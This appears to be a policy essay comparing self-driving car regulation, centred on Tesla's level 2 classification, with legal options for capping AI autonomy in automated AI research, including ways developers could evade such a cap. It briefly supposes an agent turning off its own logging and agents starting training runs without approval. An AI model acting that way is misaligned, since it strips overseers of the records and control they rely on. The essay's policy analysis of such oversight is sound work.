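The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, collects crash reports, investigates defects and can force recalls, but it does not license cars before sale. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company must report a crash with a level 2 system engaged if someone dies or goes to a hospital, if a vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, or if an airbag opens. From level 3 up, it must also report crashes that leave a vehicle needing a tow, and many that only damage property.

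Two clauses in the order make evasion harder. A crash counts if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before it, so handing back control just before impact does not avoid a report. A prototype counts as automated driving if its maker intends the finished version to drive itself, even if the prototype cannot do so yet.

California goes further and requires permission in advance. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles' *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), the maker of an ordinary-sized self-driving car must complete 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before it can apply to offer the car commercially. The department can limit the size of a company's fleet and where it drives. Police can send the manufacturer a notice when one of its cars breaks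 a traffic law, so the manufacturer answers for the violation when nobody was driving.

### How Tesla stayed at level 2

Tesla sells a driver-assistance system that it long called Full Self-Driving. In March 2021, when 824 cars were testing its City Streets feature, Tesla staff told California officials that the company considered itself "firmly in L2", according to call notes released by the California DMV (2021). A Tesla engineer said that a tweet by Elon Musk about reaching level 5 that year did not match engineering reality. To move to a higher level, the cars would need to drive one or two million miles per human intervention.

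Tesla promised to seek permits if it developed a level 3 feature. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reported that Tesla expected Full Self-Driving to stay at level 2 even after releasing it to all customers.

Tesla therefore did not need a testing permit for the system or have to file the reports a permit requires. California reconsidered in January 2022. If it had classified the cars as autonomous, Tesla would have had to disclose every crash on public roads, even those under manual control, according to Insurance Journal's *California DMV Reevaluating Approach to Regulating Tesla’s Public Self-Driving Test* (2022).

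The classification still matters for Tesla's ride-hailing service in California. In a filing with the state's utilities commission, Tesla wrote that all the service's cars operate at level 2, with a person in the driver's seat who is ready to take control. Gizmodo reports that Tesla therefore does not have to give the commission the data on mileage, passengers and stalled cars that its level 4 competitors Waymo and Zoox must provide. According to Electrek, Tesla called extending this requirement to level 2 services "burdensome". In another filing, Tesla pointed out that it trains its drivers in the classroom and on the road, audits them afterward and tells passengers which system they are riding with.

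Tesla's classification was probably correct, since a system that needs constant attention is at level 2 by definition. But Tesla's website described a system that could make trips with "no action required by the person in the driver's seat". The California DMV decided that the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" were misleading (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). A judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licenses to make and sell cars for 30 days, but the DMV gave the company time to change its marketing. Tesla stopped using the name "Autopilot" in California and avoided any suspension (California DMV, *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension*, 2026). By then, almost five years had passed since the advertisements first appeared.

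Drivers did not always watch the road as level 2 requires. Fortune (2022) reported that NHTSA had stepped up an investigation of Teslas that hit parked emergency vehicles while using partial automation. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the software's checks on driver attention, because NHTSA had found that the existing checks might not prevent misuse. NHTSA could act even though the cars were level 2, because defect law applies to cars at any level. E&E News' *NHTSA expands probe of Tesla's 'full self-driving' mode* describes a later investigation of how the system handles poor visibility, which covers more than three million cars.

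### What the car rules suggest for AI

Tesla's case shows two weaknesses that an autonomy cap would share. The maker declares the level, and it has a reason to declare a low one. The level also assumes an attentive supervisor, which the maker may not be able to guarantee. A frontier developer that ran 200 agents overnight with one engineer on duty could call them supervised, and would be technically correct even if the engineer spent the night on other work.

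California has since tried to fix the first weakness. The older rule, shown in California DMV's *Express Terms* (2025), excluded driver assistance that needs a person's constant control or active monitoring. The new rules, in California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, cover any vehicle "capable or designed with the goal of" operating at level 3 or above. The DMV may judge this from any relevant information, including demonstrations, other agencies' reports and media coverage. Read literally, the new wording could apply to a level 2 system whose maker plans to remove the driver later. Tesla plans to do so for customers' cars in the second quarter of 2027, but only inside its Robotaxi zones, according to Lambert's *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (2026).

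An AI regulator should be able to use any evidence, including job lists, staff testimony and executives' public claims, to reject a company's own label for a system. A test based on the developer's goals would work less well. OpenAI openly aims to build an automated AI researcher, so every coding agent it builds could count as designed for that purpose, even one that repairs an export button.

Autonomy levels are also easier to enforce for cars than they would be for coding agents. A car's level is part of its design, so a regulator can settle it once for thousands of identical cars, and a company that wants to change it must have its permit modified, according to the law-firm blog Inside Global Tech. A coding agent's level is a setting that an engineer can change within hours. Cars also drive on public roads, where crashes leave witnesses and police reports. Even so, according to NHTSA,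 companies had labeled level 2 systems as automated driving in their crash reports, and automated driving systems as level 2. If manufacturers can get the level wrong for a physical product, AI developers will also make some honest mistakes in their records.

California also used to require companies with testing permits to report every time someone switched off the autonomous mode. The DMV dropped this requirement because the reports "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. They mixed dangerous failures with routine or cautious interventions, so a careful driver made a car look worse. Companies now report only cases in which the driver took over because the system had failed. If AI regulators counted how often engineers refuse an agent's requests, that measure would have the same defect.

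A regulator could also copy the sequence of permits used for self-driving cars. A developer might have to run agents under close supervision for a set number of hours before applying to remove some approvals, with further stages after that. But while 50,000 safe miles are decent evidence about the next 50,000 in the same car, a clean record with this year's AI model is much weaker evidence about next year's, particularly if this year's model helped to build it.

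### Which legal tools could carry a cap

Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would give a new agency the powers needed to enforce an autonomy limit. Stan reports that the agency would focus on models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and would set standards for testing and human control. It could make approval of listed actions a license condition, and auditors inside each laboratory would report directly to it. Employees who disabled safeguards, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties.

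Those penalties would cover an engineer who switches off an approval step, if the law counts the step as a safeguard. They would be much harder to apply to an engineer who approves everything in eight seconds, because that engineer has disabled nothing. They would not apply to an agent that turns off its own logging. To cover that case, the agency would need a rule that makes the company answerable for what its system does, as California's traffic notices do. The plan could implement a cap better than any other tool discussed here, but it is not law.

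Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to a legal duty of meaningful supervision. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against automation bias, override its output and stop it. Another article requires organizations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 14 also requires oversight to be proportionate to the system's level of autonomy, but it doesn't set a maximum level.

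In the EU AI Act, "high-risk" refers to certain uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and to safety parts of regulated products. It covers an agent that ranks job applicants but not one that writes training code, however little supervision that agent has. The European Commission can add uses to the list only within eight areas, and AI research is not among them. The Act also exempts systems built solely for scientific research and development. Regulators could not use Article 14, on human oversight, to impose a cap on AI research unless the EU amended the Act, although the article's wording would be a good model for one.

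California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. AI policy writer Dean Ball notes in his Hyperdimensional essay on self-improvement that both laws cover risks from a company's internal use of its models and refer to loss of control, so automated AI research is at least within their scope. But the laws don't prescribe specific safeguards, and no one routinely checks that companies follow their published policies.

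SB 53 could nonetheless make a voluntary autonomy limit enforceable today. It requires large developers to follow their own published policies, so a company whose policy said "a person approves every large training run" would break the law by letting an agent start one without approval. The company could later remove that commitment if it published the revised policy with a justification. Penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation, while Anthropic takes in about $185 million a day at its third-quarter pace.

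The size of the penalty matters for any version of a cap. NHTSA can fine a company at most about $139 million for a related series of crash-reporting violations, or about 18 hours of Anthropic's revenue. The EU can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the rules on high-risk systems. At Anthropic's third-quarter revenue pace, that would be about $2 billion, enough to influence a decision about removing an approval step.

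On September 29, 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

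Those standards could include a short list of actions that need a person's approval, and the auditors could check that companies follow it. This is probably the fastest route to a working cap in the United States, because Congress would not have to act. But a company that broke a voluntary commitment would mainly risk its reputation and its relations with the White House. The accord also does not bind developers that have not signed, including those in China.

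### How developers could escape a cap

The easiest way to evade an autonomy limit would be to relabel the work. A developer could describe an unsupervised run as an evaluation, call changes to training code maintenance, or name an inattentive engineer as supervisor. Lawyers could defend some of these labels, much as Tesla could defend level 2. The best response is to write the law so that labels matter less. For example, if no agent may start a training run above a certain size until a person has approved it, calling the run an evaluation doesn't exempt it. A version of NHTSA's 30-second clause would also help. If agents prepared a run without supervision and an engineer took over only to start it, the law could treat the run as unsupervised unless the engineer could explain it.

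A list of actions would not stop a company from moving the work to a country without the limit. Tesla opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, when Texas, unlike California, did not require a state permit for driverless cars. A car in Austin cannot pick up passengers in San Francisco, but a training method that agents discover in one country can improve a model in another within minutes. A cap that depended on where the chips are would therefore be easy to evade.

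Lawmakers could make the cap harder to evade by applying it to the company and its staff wherever they work, so that an American developer would have to obey it in a data center abroad. They could also require a person to approve any outside method before it is used in a large domestic training run. A developer could still move its headquarters, but it would have to find chips, staff and customers under another government's rules. A threat to move is more credible from a small laboratory than from a company with $895 billion in spending commitments.

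Developers that never accept the cap are a harder problem. A law in one country would not bind a rival government, and anyone can run an openly downloadable model without approvals. Khanna's bill calls on the administration to seek enforceable agreements with other countries and to use targeted export controls, but these might not work. The loss from acting alone depends on how strict the cap is. If a rule reserved 5% of the old research work for people and slowed algorithmic progress by the 17% calculated earlier, a developer that obeyed it would fall behind an equally good rival that didn't by about two months of progress a year.

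Some countries would accept that burden for better control, and others would not. A developer with a long lead could accept it more easily. To slow self-improvement much, legislators would need a much stricter cap, which would burden domestic companies more.

Vague definitions could also defeat a cap in court. American judges can strike down a criminal law that does not give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids. A statute that sent people to prison for allowing a model to "recursively self-improve", without defining the term, would be much less clear than a ban on disabling a logging system. It would invite a challenge for lack of fair notice, and a developer could afford to fight the statute for years.

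Agencies can work with a less precise limit than criminal courts can. The DMV did not need an exact boundary between assistance and autonomy to decide that Tesla's product names misled buyers, although its decision came two years after the accusation. Legislators could set civil penalties for disputes over whether approval was meaningful and reserve prison for deliberate acts, such as forging approval records. Companies could also ask the regulator for a ruling before starting work, as researchers could under MIRI's draft treaty.

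### Four regimes compared

Instead of capping autonomy, regulators could restrict what a model can do, restrict how much computing power goes into it, or only require companies to publish their policies. The cap in the table is the most workable kind, a list of actions that need a person's approval at frontier developers.

| | Autonomy cap | Capability limit | Computing limit | Disclosure only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
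| Clarity | Clear list, unclear standard of approval | Poor, because test results are uncertain | Best, because it is a number | Good |
| Cost to ordinary programming | Low, but high if it covered all agents | Could remove the best coding agents | None at first | Almost none |
| Ease of checking | Needs a company's internal records | Needs the model and good tests | Easiest for large training runs | Policy is public, compliance is not |
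| Resistance to evasion | Weak against rubber stamps | Fairly strong, if tests reveal the ability | Weakens as algorithms improve | Nothing to evade |

A developer cannot disguise a breach of a capability limit by supervising the model, but capability is hard to measure. METR's estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon was so uncertain that METR could not have established whether the model was legal under a 24-hour limit. A developer could argue for the low end of the range while its critics argued for the high end.

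The computing limit is the easiest to enforce, because inspectors can count chips and estimate how many operations a training run used. Programmers would keep the agents they have, though later agents might improve more slowly. But if algorithms improve at the rate Scher and colleagues estimate, a limit left unchanged for two years would by then allow models that needed nine times as much computation when it was set. Regulators would have to lower the limit regularly, and it still wouldn't cover small experiments.

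Disclosure puts almost no burden on programmers, and Ball thinks it is the right starting point. He doubts that officials could now write safety standards that improve on what laboratories already do, and he thinks an attempt would probably make things worse. He also expects advanced AI to change which standards are possible. He wants private organizations to act as independent verifiers under federal oversight. Early drafts of both state laws required audits, but legislators removed that requirement, leaving questions such as who would qualify as an auditor unresolved. Ball accepts that verifiers could become too close to the industry, make it expensive for new companies to enter the field, or treat their reviews as a formality.

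His argument is stronger against detailed technical standards than against a short list of required approvals. A rule that a person must decide on each large training run does not specify how to train safely, so officials need less expertise to write it. They would still need some expertise to choose the approvals and keep the list current. Disclosure alone is weak because a company could openly describe a self-improvement loop that runs without people, follow its description exactly and break no law. Verification would only confirm that the description was accurate.

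Using the computing limit's thresholds could make an autonomy cap somewhat clearer. SB 53 applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its strictest duties apply only to those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Legislators could use these thresholds to decide who must obtain approvals, so insurers and students would not have to ask whether the law applied to them. But the thresholds would also exempt small companies that work mainly on self-improvement. A startup such as Recursive could stay below the revenue limit for years, and its agents could start training runs without anyone's approval.
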